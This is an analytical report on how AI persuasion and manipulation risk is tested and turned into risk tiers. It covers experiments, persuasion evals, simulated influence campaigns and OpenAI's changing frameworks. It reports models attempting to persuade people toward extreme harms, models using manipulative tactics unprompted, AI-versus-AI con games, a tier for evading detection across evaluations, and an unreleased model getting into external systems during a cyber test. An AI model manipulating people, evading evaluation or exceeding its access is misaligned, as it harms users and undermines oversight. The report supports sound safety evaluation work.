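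In the Nature study, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, even though all had instructions to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasive AI could exploit gaps in what models know.

The effects faded but didn't disappear. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people in the UK experiments retained between 36% and 42% of the original change. In the Nature study, people retained about a third.

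These experiments have good internal validity. Most had thousands of participants and random assignment, and researchers published their analysis plans in advance. Few people dropped out of the 2025 UK study, and its main results held when the researchers accounted for those who did.

These tests are reproducible in some respects. Hackenburg and colleagues published their code and materials, which let Chen and colleagues reuse the exact instruction telling models to provide facts. The instruction made little difference overall, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The most effective prompt for one model may therefore work poorly for another, so a developer that tries only one prompt could underestimate its model's effect.

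External validity is again the weakest point. The participants were mostly paid volunteers from online platforms who had agreed to talk about politics. In the Nature study, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

### Automated tests

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so a developer can't easily repeat them for every new model version. Automated tests replace the human target, the human judge or both with AI models.

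The Attempt to Persuade Eval measures whether a model is willing to persuade at all. Kowal, Timm and colleagues, from the research organisation FAR.AI and several universities, presented it in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025). They instruct the model to persuade a user that a statement is true. GPT-4o plays a user who disagrees and also judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and incitement to murder. The test takes about ten minutes to run on a commercial model.

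The test exposed a gap in the models' safeguards. GPT-4o refused every request for direct help with 100 extremely harmful acts, but when the researchers asked it to persuade someone else to commit such acts, it tried in 59 cases.

FAR.AI told the developers about its results. According to its update *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, later versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini then made far fewer attempts. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied with fewer than 10% of requests on the most harmful topics. But Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

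Small changes to the test can greatly affect such rates. Gemini 3 Pro's attempt rate was about 90% when it had little time to reason before answering and about 25% when it had more. It was 75% after the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, one of which told the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it". A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact test settings.

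The AI judge is fairly reliable for yes-or-no decisions. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 84% of messages overall, but on only 77% for the most harmful topics. It could not grade how hard a model was trying, and matched the intended strength on a 100-point scale only about 2% of the time. With other judges, GPT-4o's attempt rate on the most harmful topics ranged from 56% to 65%.

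The test's external validity is more doubtful. It measures whether a model obeys an instruction to persuade. This is useful for judging how much the model would help a malicious user, but doesn't show whether it manipulates people on its own initiative. "Propensity" therefore means something different here than in the Google DeepMind studies, where researchers counted manipulative tactics.

Simulated users also behave differently from people, so tests that rely on them can overestimate how often a model manipulates. When Akbulut and colleagues repeated their propensity test with simulated users, the share of responses with manipulative tactics more than doubled, from 30.3% to 64.5% when the model was told to manipulate and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was given only a goal.

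Automated tests are the easiest to reproduce. In a five-week student project, Begmuratov ran part of the Attempt to Persuade Eval on four openly available models, using 100 conspiracy theories. The models tried to persuade in 85% to 100% of cases, in line with the original results. Commercial models are harder to retest because companies replace them. Some earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 were no longer available by the time Kowal and colleagues wrote their update.

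Other automated tests cover more specific behaviour, such as flattery and tricks to keep users talking (DarkBench) or deception and power-seeking (MACHIAVELLI). Akbulut and colleagues object that such benchmarks can record attempts at manipulation but not whether they work, because that depends on how a person reacts. The benchmarks are still useful for checking each new version of a model cheaply and deciding where an experiment with people is worth the cost.

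### Simulated influence campaigns

A test of one conversation can't show whether AI agents could run an influence operation, which involves many accounts, repeated messages and opponents who respond. Some researchers therefore simulate the audience as well as the campaign.

*IO Factory* (2026) presents a simulator for this purpose. It is based on the idea that a message's effect depends on who seems to have sent it, how often people see it and whether they trust the source. Researchers can vary the stages of a campaign and what appears in the simulated users' feeds, and compare the outcome with a baseline.

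*Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) describes simulations in which two campaigns with limited budgets compete for the opinions of AI agents with different personas. The agents' opinions drifted even when nobody was trying to influence them, so the researchers had to subtract this drift from the total change in opinion to measure a campaign's success. That success also depended on when the opponent spent its budget, which a test with only one campaign would not show.

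The agents running the campaigns sometimes failed to argue for the side the researchers had assigned them. This threatens the simulation's internal validity, since a campaign might fail only because its agents argued for the wrong side. The researchers recommend checking for this.

Simulations like these are good for comparing strategies, and other researchers can repeat them if they have the code and the same models. But they are very weak evidence about real elections. Opinions spread differently among the AI agents than in a standard mathematical model of the same population, and it may be that neither resembles a real electorate. An agent that persuades 1,000 copies of a language model may have learned only what works on language models.

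### Ethical limits

An experiment that seriously manipulated people would harm them, so researchers can only test milder manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues consider causing real harm in an experiment indefensible, so they used invented supplements and small bonuses, and afterwards explained the deception in a video and a text, followed by a compulsory quiz. Their results provide little evidence about whether a model could persuade someone to risk their life savings.

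Researchers cannot ethically test a model's ability to persuade real people on some subjects, such as joining a terrorist group. This is one reason Kowal and colleagues measured models' attempts instead of their success.

Consent also makes testing difficult because the Code emphasises influence that people don't notice. The more participants know about an experiment, the less it resembles hidden influence. Researchers can compromise by getting consent for a conversation and revealing some of the details later. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants agreed to take part and could stop at any time, but learned only afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. Researchers who ran a persuasion study on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView went further and did not tell users about it, which raised what Kowal and colleagues call severe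 ethical concerns.

King writes that Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test manipulation where more is at stake, such as in discussions of deeply held personal beliefs. It also plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents.

### What the tests don't measure

None of these experiments measures covert influence over months. The Google DeepMind studies hid the model's goal, but only for one conversation, and the political experiments that followed up a month later did so to measure how much of the original effect remained. A companion chatbot might shift someone's politics slightly each week by choosing which news to mention. These small changes could add up or fade as quickly as they arrive, and the user might also notice them. Nine-minute conversations can't show which of these outcomes is more likely.

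The experiments also don't cover high-stakes decision-makers. A finance minister has advisers, expert knowledge and good reason to be suspicious, while most participants come from websites that pay people to answer surveys. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and still 5.4 points among those who knew more. This is only weak evidence about people such as central bankers, whose expertise goes far beyond knowing more than most survey participants.

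There is some evidence about lower-level decisions. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* cites research on more than 780,000 consumer complaints, where AI-generated ones got a favourable outcome 42.9% of the time, compared with 36.4% for human-written complaints. The AI-generated complaints may have done better because they were clearer, which isn't manipulation. A developer could run role-plays with former officials who agree to take part, but they would have much less to lose than serving officials.

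Effects on whole populations are just as uncertain. The experiments leave out friends who argue back, rival campaigns and journalists who expose the operation. They also can't show how many voters would have the conversation at all. Hackenburg and colleagues think this may be the most important limit on AI persuasion in practice, because people may be least willing to have the long, fact-filled conversations that work best in experiments.

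## How could test results be turned into a risk tier?

A risk tier is a line that a model either has or hasn't crossed. Such lines are easiest to draw where the danger depends on completing a task, such as breaking into a protected computer system. A model either can or can't do this, and developers can rank such tasks by how long they would take a human expert. Lines for biological weapons are harder to draw because nobody can safely test the whole process, but the process still consists of technical steps, and experts have some idea which ones stop amateurs.

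Manipulating a population has no such task. If a model moves opinions by three points out of 100 in one conversation, the harm it could do still depends on how many people talk with it, how often they come back and whether anyone is steering the conversations towards a goal. Deceiving one powerful official is more like a task, since the official either signs the order or doesn't, but a realistic test would be difficult to stage.

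It can be hard to turn test results into a tier for other risks too. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares developers' safety frameworks, describes one company's indicators as mostly qualitative in every risk area, with no clear mapping to particular tests. METR warns that benchmark scores don't map clearly onto real-world harm, and its warning covers its example tests for all four of the Code's specified risks.

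### METR's template and other proposals

METR's template for a Safety and Security Framework has had three versions, and only the first has a tier for manipulation. METR wrote that version in April 2025, when the Code was still in its third draft, and described its own definition as "vague" in a note. In August, METR made its tiers for cyber-attacks, weapons and automated AI research more specific because the final Code required measurable tiers, but it deleted the manipulation tier and left a blank.

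| Version | Tier for harmful manipulation | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Able to manipulate people at scale into harmful actions they wouldn't otherwise take | Safety training, filters and monitoring of conversations; a usage policy against manipulation |
| August 2025 | Blank | As in April, plus no training or prompting to influence users secretly, a published model specification and system prompt, and coordination with companies that build on the model |
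| November 2025 | Blank | As in August, plus monitoring for large-scale political propaganda and other systematic manipulation |

The safeguards therefore became more detailed, but the tier that should trigger them disappeared. Even without the tier, a developer could adopt most of them for every model. Of these safeguards, coordination addresses reach most directly. METR gives the example of social media platforms limiting uses of a model that would favour certain political groups.

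The November version also mentions persuasion under sabotage, a separate risk in which a model undermines its developer's safety work. A model reaches that tier if it has "extreme and/or superhuman" ability in a narrow field such as persuasion. METR doesn't define "superhuman" here, and a model that beats elite debaters in short text conversations arguably already qualifies.

Other proposals are no more precise. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a Critical Capability Level, its term for a capability threshold, for models with "powerful manipulative capabilities". The Future of Life Institute calls this threshold exploratory. Vanschoren's study for the Joint Research Centre proposes a "dual trigger" that combines a model's capabilities with its results on safety benchmarks. For manipulation, this could combine a persuasion score with a measure of how readily the model deceives people. The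 problem extends beyond manipulation. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute still urged OpenAI to make its framework's thresholds measurable.

### Possible measures

The simplest option is to base the tier on how far a model moves opinions compared with a human persuader or a fixed message, such as a video. The choice of comparison matters a great deal. In the 2026 experiment with debaters, the AI's lead was twice as large over ordinary people as over coached experts. A video costs less than a team of debaters and stays the same from year to year, so it is useful for tracking progress, but a weak video will make any model look impressive.

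The first experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a strong three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he supported lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. The video raised support for immigrants' access to such benefits by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and a conversation with Claude raised it by 0.36. Five weeks later, both effects were still a little over half their original size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not have reached a risk tier that required a model to clearly beat the video.

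Whatever the comparison, the test should measure people's opinions before and after they see the message, or compare their opinions with those of a control group. Chen and colleagues point out that people's ratings of how persuasive a message seems rarely correlate with its actual effect, although they are much easier to collect. They criticise OpenAI's assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on such ratings.

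A second candidate is the cost of persuading one person, which reflects how hard it is to get people to talk with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to a political chat and got 55 conversations. Including computing, each conversation cost $3.68. They assumed a conversation would raise support by five percentage points, roughly the effect that remained after five weeks. That means one persuaded person for every 20 conversations, or $74 per person. Offering people a dollar to chat reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid surveys, reduced it to $48.

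Their estimate for video advertising was $100, which makes chatbots look cheaper. But they assumed that an advertisement would have only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, where people pay less attention, and that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest answer from 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. With the median, the cost of advertising falls to about $7:

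$0.05 per viewing ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7 per persuaded person

Which method is cheaper therefore depends on one assumption. Cost also doesn't measure scale. Chen and colleagues calculated that talking with every active Prolific user in the United States would persuade only about 5,500 people. Advertising prices, which rise before elections, aren't a model capability, so cost could supplement a tier under the Code but couldn't define one.

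A tier for high-stakes decision-makers could use the model's success rate against a particular group, such as former finance officials in a role-play. Suppose a model persuades 10 of 30 officials to approve a harmful recommendation. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 19% to 51%, so the experiment could detect only a large change between models. The experiment would also need a comparison with human advisers, since some officials might approve the recommendation whoever made it. In its November version, METR notes that one risk may need several tiers to cover different scenarios. Manipulation probably needs at least two, one for populations and one for decision-makers.

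A fourth option is to test whether an AI agent can run a whole influence campaign: choosing an audience, creating accounts, writing messages, answering opponents and changing its approach when something fails. A developer could score the agent by how long a human team would need to do the same work, much as METR scores hacking. A model might enter the tier when it succeeds in half its attempts at a simulated campaign that would take professionals a month. This test fits the Code's focus on frontier capabilities better than a persuasion score does, since older models are unlikely to reach that threshold. Its weakness is that an agent can complete every stage of a simulated campaign without changing any real person's mind.

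The rate at which a model uses manipulative tactics is easier to measure, but it can't define a tier on its own because it is a propensity, not a capability. It can also be a poor predictor of whether the manipulation succeeds, as it was in Google DeepMind's experiments on public policy. The rate would work better as an extra condition. For example, a developer might apply stricter safeguards to a moderately persuasive model if it also misled people without being told to.

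The campaign test best matches the harm the Code describes, but only the first measure, the change in opinions, is already supported by large experiments with real people.

### A worked example

The following tier is an illustration, not a proposal from any developer or regulator. Suppose a model reaches the tier when a conversation with it moves participants' opinions 2 points further, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a conversation with a skilled human persuader does. Suppose also that participants' answers have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 25 points.

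The developer randomly assigns each participant to the model or to a human. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, so each group needs:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2² = 2,450 people

That makes 4,900 participants. For a 1-point difference, each group needs four times as many people, about 9,800.

A sample of 4,900 is enough to distinguish a 2-point lead from no lead, but often too small to show whether a model is above or below the 2-point threshold. The margin of error is about 1.4 points either way, so a measured lead of 1 point is compatible with a true lead between −0.4 and 2.4 points. To be confident that a model is below the tier, the developer would need a measured lead below 0.6 points. A model with a true lead of 1 point would produce such a result only about 29% of the time. With 9,800 people per group, the chance of confidently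 placing that model below the tier rises to 80%.

Developers can use smaller samples if they also ask for people's opinions before the conversation. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required sample by 64%, from 2,450 to about 880 per group.

Using human persuaders further increases the sample size needed. If 50 of them hold 49 conversations each, the results aren't fully independent, because some persuaders are better than others. Even if differences between persuaders account for only 2% of the variation, the developer needs about twice as many human conversations for the same precision.

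### Testing before each release

Money is not the main obstacle. Chen and colleagues paid about $2.39 per chatbot conversation on Prolific. At that price, 4,900 participants would cost about $12,000 and 19,600 about $47,000, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. The human persuaders would cost more, since 2,450 ten-minute conversations take over 400 hours.

The larger difficulty is the number of experiments a developer would need. Persuasiveness varies by topic, so testing one topic isn't enough. Testing three topics in two languages would take 29,400 people for one version of one model, not counting experiments with voice or different instructions.

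A more practical approach would be to run cheap automated tests on every version and save the full experiment for major releases, new features such as voice, or a marked rise in the automated scores. Vanschoren's study for the Joint Research Centre recommends such tiered testing, with the most expensive evaluations only for some models. The automated tests could miss a model whose attempts at persuasion are no more frequent than its predecessor's but more successful.

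Developers could also compare each new model with the previous one instead of with people. If the old model's lead over human persuaders is known, adding the new model's lead over the old one gives an estimate of the new model's lead over them. But the errors accumulate with each comparison. Two comparisons with a margin of error of 1.4 points each give a combined margin of about 2 points, as large as the tier itself, so developers would have to repeat the comparison with human persuaders regularly.

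Companies could share that expense by testing several models against the same group of persuaders. The Code's recitals encourage signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the chairs said they drafted the safety chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. That is few enough for a joint experiment to be manageable.

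### Would the example satisfy Measure 4.1?

The example meets two of Measure 4.1's conditions for a tier. It concerns a capability, and it is measurable if the Framework specifies the topics, the participants, the model's instructions and who counts as a skilled persuader. The Framework also has to specify how fast and how much the model may write, because the AI in the 2026 experiment lost its lead over coached debaters when it was held to human limits on speed and length.

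The example does not meet the remaining condition, that at least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities, because without those limits the AI already led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. A signatory with a comparable model could keep the 2-point tier as one it has reached, with matching safeguards, but it would also need a higher tier.

A 2-point tier is also too low for a sensible safety margin. Updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 made it 3.5 points more persuasive. A developer that allowed for a similar improvement after the test would have to treat a model as having reached the tier even if it was 1.5 points less persuasive than the human experts.

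A tier at 10 points would be more workable. The developer could subtract 3.5 points for later improvements and 1.4 for sampling error, and act when a model's measured lead reached about 5 points. The developer would also need to subtract something for weak elicitation, unless the test already used the best known methods. The AI in the debating experiment would be just below the 5-point threshold when compared with coached experts and well above it when compared with ordinary people, so the choice of human baseline would determine whether the developer acted.

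Developers have to set some of the margin by judgement. The Code requires the margin to account for how accurate similar assessments have been, and there is little record of that for manipulation. In its April version, METR suggested numerical margins where developers can calibrate a test with little uncertainty, and expert judgement elsewhere. A developer could calculate the part of the margin that covers sampling error, but would have to judge how a persuasion score translates into harm.

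Converting the test result into a tier is the weakest part of the example, because a signatory must also justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and a 10-point lead does not by itself show where harm becomes unacceptable. When Chen and colleagues offered people a dollar to chat, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If a model had a 10-point lead over human persuaders in those conversations, the lead would average only 0.09 points across everyone who saw the advertisement. The same model could have far more influence in a product that already has a large audience, so a developer could require stronger safeguards at the same capability level once a product passes a certain number of users.

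The result also would not show whether repeated conversations add to the effect, whether the effect would change how people vote, or whether the model gained its 10 points by honest means.

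## Why did OpenAI drop persuasion from its own framework, and what does it do under the Code?

In December 2023, OpenAI published a scale of risk levels for persuasion, something the Code would later require. It dropped the scale in April 2025, three months before the final Code appeared. OpenAI still signed the Code, and in May 2026 it published a framework that covers harmful manipulation again, but without risk levels.

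### The persuasion category of 2023

The scale was part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's plan for catastrophic risks. OpenAI defined these as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severely harm or kill many people. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four tracked categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), model autonomy and persuasion.

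OpenAI built the persuasion levels around how much human effort persuasion takes. Persuading people well usually takes a lot, such as a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a polished podcast. Once a model can match a certain kind of human persuasion, anyone who can use the model can produce that kind with almost no effort.

| Level | What the model can match or do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
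|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

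OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated high risk after safeguards, and to stop developing one that still rated critical. The persuasion category also included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access).

The company admitted that its levels were speculative. The lower ones are easy enough to test, because researchers can compare a model with an opinion piece or an ordinary person. The level that would have stopped a release, "country-wide change agent," is much vaguer. It presumably means someone who can shift the opinions of a whole nation, but OpenAI didn't define it, and it's hard to imagine an experiment that would compare a model with such a person.

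### How OpenAI tested and rated its models

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's report on that model's safety tests, applies the scale. To test persuasion through text, OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on selected political topics, and compared the results with those of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated it just above the threshold for medium.

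The voice test was larger, with more than 3,800 participants from US states without a close Senate race. They listened to a recorded clip or had a spoken conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the speaker, and OpenAI measured the change in which party they would hypothetically support. GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations. A week later, almost none of the AI's effect remained, at 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips. OpenAI rated the voice version low. After the follow-up survey, it played participants clips that supported the opposing view, to limit any lasting influence.

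A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. GPT-4o was rated low in the other three categories, so persuasion was the only reason its overall rating was medium.

OpenAI also used two games in which one AI model tries to manipulate another. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes both. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and the other plays a victim who has $100 and instructions to allocate it rationally. The score is the average amount the con artist gets from the victim. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without revealing that this is the goal.

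*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) sorts nine persuasion tests by what they measure, and classes both games as tests of behaviour in which the task requires manipulation. In that respect they are closer to the Code's subject than an opinion survey is, although the target is only a chatbot.

Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or below after safeguards. It isn't clear that later models would have met that limit. The AI that beat elite debaters in the 2026 experiment was much more persuasive than "an ordinary person", at least in short text conversations. Whether it would have rated high depends on what counts as a "country-wide change agent".

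### Why OpenAI removed the category

OpenAI published the second version of the framework on 15 April 2025. It has two lists, and persuasion is on neither. The Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and OpenAI tests for these before each major release. The Research Categories are areas that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking, such as a model's ability to act alone for long periods.

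In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company gives two reasons. Many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and persuasion risks don't meet the criteria for inclusion. There are five criteria for a Tracked Category:

- Plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
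- Severe: the harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could have caused the harm at that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI doesn't specify which of these criteria persuasion fails. Severity seems the most likely, since a manipulated election doesn't normally cause deaths. But the company's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk was nearly as demanding, and persuasion was on its list of tracked risks then.

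The last criterion is a better explanation, because slow changes in public opinion aren't instantaneous and voters can often reverse the consequences at the next election. Persuasion may also fail on measurability, because OpenAI could measure changes of opinion but not how closely they tracked severe harm. It has a stronger case on "net new", even though propaganda is ancient, because the criterion takes account of cost and the 2023 category was based on the idea of nearly free persuasion.

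None of this explains why persuasion didn't become a Research Category. Nuclear and radiological capabilities also didn't qualify for tracking, partly because so much of the relevant information is classified, and OpenAI made them a Research Category. It promises to develop threat models and better tests for everything in those categories. If persuasion is important but hard to measure, it seems to belong there too.

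### What OpenAI offered instead

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, lists three replacements: the Model Spec, in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave; its restriction on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

The company also said it would keep studying the persuasive and "relational" capabilities of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. As part of its societal response, it pointed to its work with C2PA, which develops technical standards for recording where media came from, and to its support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California. It has since backed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*.

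All of these could reduce manipulation, but OpenAI can't use any of them to determine when a new model is too persuasive to release without stronger safeguards. Labels also don't help someone who already knows she is talking with a chatbot and finds it convincing anyway.

### Critics and supporters

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the change for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, thought the company had ignored context, since persuasion might be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said it would be troubling if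 companies lowered the priority of risks just as AI systems approached them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected most to OpenAI leaving persuasion off the research list. He agreed that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but didn't think this excused OpenAI. The company itself had described the critical level as a model that can talk almost anyone into acting against their interests, and he thought it would be strange to leave that to society alone.

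In Goldman and Kahn's article, an anonymous safety researcher at another organisation gave the fullest defence of the change. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is hard to test for before release and less clearly defined than a chemical attack or a cyber-attack. Several experts also praised the new framework as a whole. One forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called it clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together but found parts of it inadequate.

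Etzioni offered no evidence about OpenAI's motives. Bogen's concern is better supported. In the large UK experiments, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in March 2025, a few weeks before it removed the persuasion category, was clearly more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The anonymous researcher is right that testing is difficult, but that is a reason to do more research on the tests. Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion to OpenAI and added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months after OpenAI removed the category.

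### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI had to address persuasion again because of the Code. On 28 May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The 20-page document is both the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires and the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI wrote for the Code.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applies the relevant parts of the framework to specific legal duties. The framework had no part on manipulation to apply, because OpenAI had removed persuasion from it a year earlier.

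OpenAI took its definitions of cyber offence and weapons risks almost word for word from the Code, but it rewrote the definition of harmful manipulation:

- OpenAI mentions only the distortion of behaviour, not of beliefs, although its examples include campaigns to manipulate public opinion.
- It doesn't mention high-stakes decision-makers. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.
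- It leaves out the Code's three means of manipulation and its emphasis on long conversations and unnoticed influence.

The examples follow the word "including", so the definition doesn't rule out deceiving a central banker or using a chatbot to gradually change its users' politics. But OpenAI's examples are kinds of manipulation that investigators can find by looking for suspicious groups of accounts. A developer that started from this definition could easily write scenarios about troll farms and none about private conversations.

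For all four risks, OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes, as an example of severe harm, the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, but it is still not much help in judging how serious a manipulation campaign is. A campaign that changes an election result through many small effects may kill nobody, damage no property and involve no single incident. It can still count as a systemic risk, because the threshold is only an example.

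The bigger difference is in how OpenAI analyses the four risks.

| Risk | Does OpenAI estimate probability and severity? | Published risk tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes | Three |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Three, mainly about biological and chemical threats |
| Loss of control | Yes | Three, most of them provisional |
| Harmful manipulation | No | None |

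OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the field is so new, and says it is in the early stages of developing a way to assess the risk. The section on tiers has one short paragraph under the heading for harmful manipulation. In it, OpenAI warns that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but doesn't describe a tier.

Novelty alone can't explain the gap. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, yet it published three of them with descriptions and examples. For instance, a model reaches the second tier if it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. That ability is hardly easier to measure than persuasion, which researchers have tested on tens of thousands of people.

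### Later versions

OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed its position since May 2026. The *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms and policies, shows only formatting and editorial changes in September. No post on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November announced a new version of the framework. The company has promised to publish material changes to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of making them, so a new manipulation tier should become public soon after it is adopted.

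The Preparedness Framework will probably change sooner. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was working on another version in August, after an unreleased model got into external systems during a cyber test. The company was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's stated reasons for the revision concern hacking and containing its models, not persuasion.

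### The case for monitoring after release

OpenAI argues in the Frontier Governance Framework that safeguards such as monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing models beforehand. The comparison is slightly odd, because a test doesn't reduce risk by itself. Measuring how well a model explains virology, for example, doesn't prevent an attack, but it helps the developer decide whether to add safeguards. Monitoring is one possible safeguard, but it also produces evidence, and OpenAI has a reasonable argument that this evidence is better than a persuasion score.

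The main support for that argument comes from OpenAI's threat reports, which describe the influence operations the company has found among its users. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that OpenAI's services had not significantly increased the audiences of the operations the company had stopped. Michigan Public (2024) quoted Ben Nimmo, who investigates such operations for OpenAI, as explaining that AI lets propagandists produce more content and translate it better, but they still have to get it in front of people in a credible way.

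Later operations fit this pattern. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a Chinese-origin campaign that tried to exploit Americans' worries about data centres and energy prices. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. In August 2026 the company banned Russian accounts that were promoting a supposed institute of international experts. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reported that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from the institute's website were copies of other people's work. OpenAI's models hadn't written the website's content, so testing how well they write propaganda would have revealed nothing about it.

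The most detailed evidence is in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. It describes a Russian operation and an Iranian one.

The Russian operators worked mainly in Latin America, where they tried to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence local politics. They ran a fake research centre whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that those employees produced much of the centre's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, some of which spread widely enough to prompt official denials. But according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they used it mostly to write reports to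 their superiors.

One of those reports described an influence operation whose operators claimed to have tricked schools in Peru. They said they had posed as an education authority and got the schools to organise events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI thought this was probably the widest-reaching influence operation it had found.

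A persuasion test before release would not have predicted any of this, because the operation relied on the schools trusting a false identity rather than on ChatGPT's eloquence. Monitoring gave OpenAI access to the operators' own reports. By comparing them with events, OpenAI found that the operators sometimes took credit for things they hadn't done. It also found that false stories reached more people through established news outlets than through fake social media accounts. Developers need this kind of information about reach to estimate how much harm a campaign might do, and laboratory experiments can't provide it.

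### What monitoring can miss

The Iranian operation shows the limits of this approach as well as its value. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The first appeared in July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts. The company may have closed some accounts earlier, but most of the articles could already have been published by then.

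Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians because it helped them write English that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to print. He thought a similar operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. Before release, a developer could test a model for this by asking people who aren't native English speakers to write articles with and without it, and having editors decide which they would publish.

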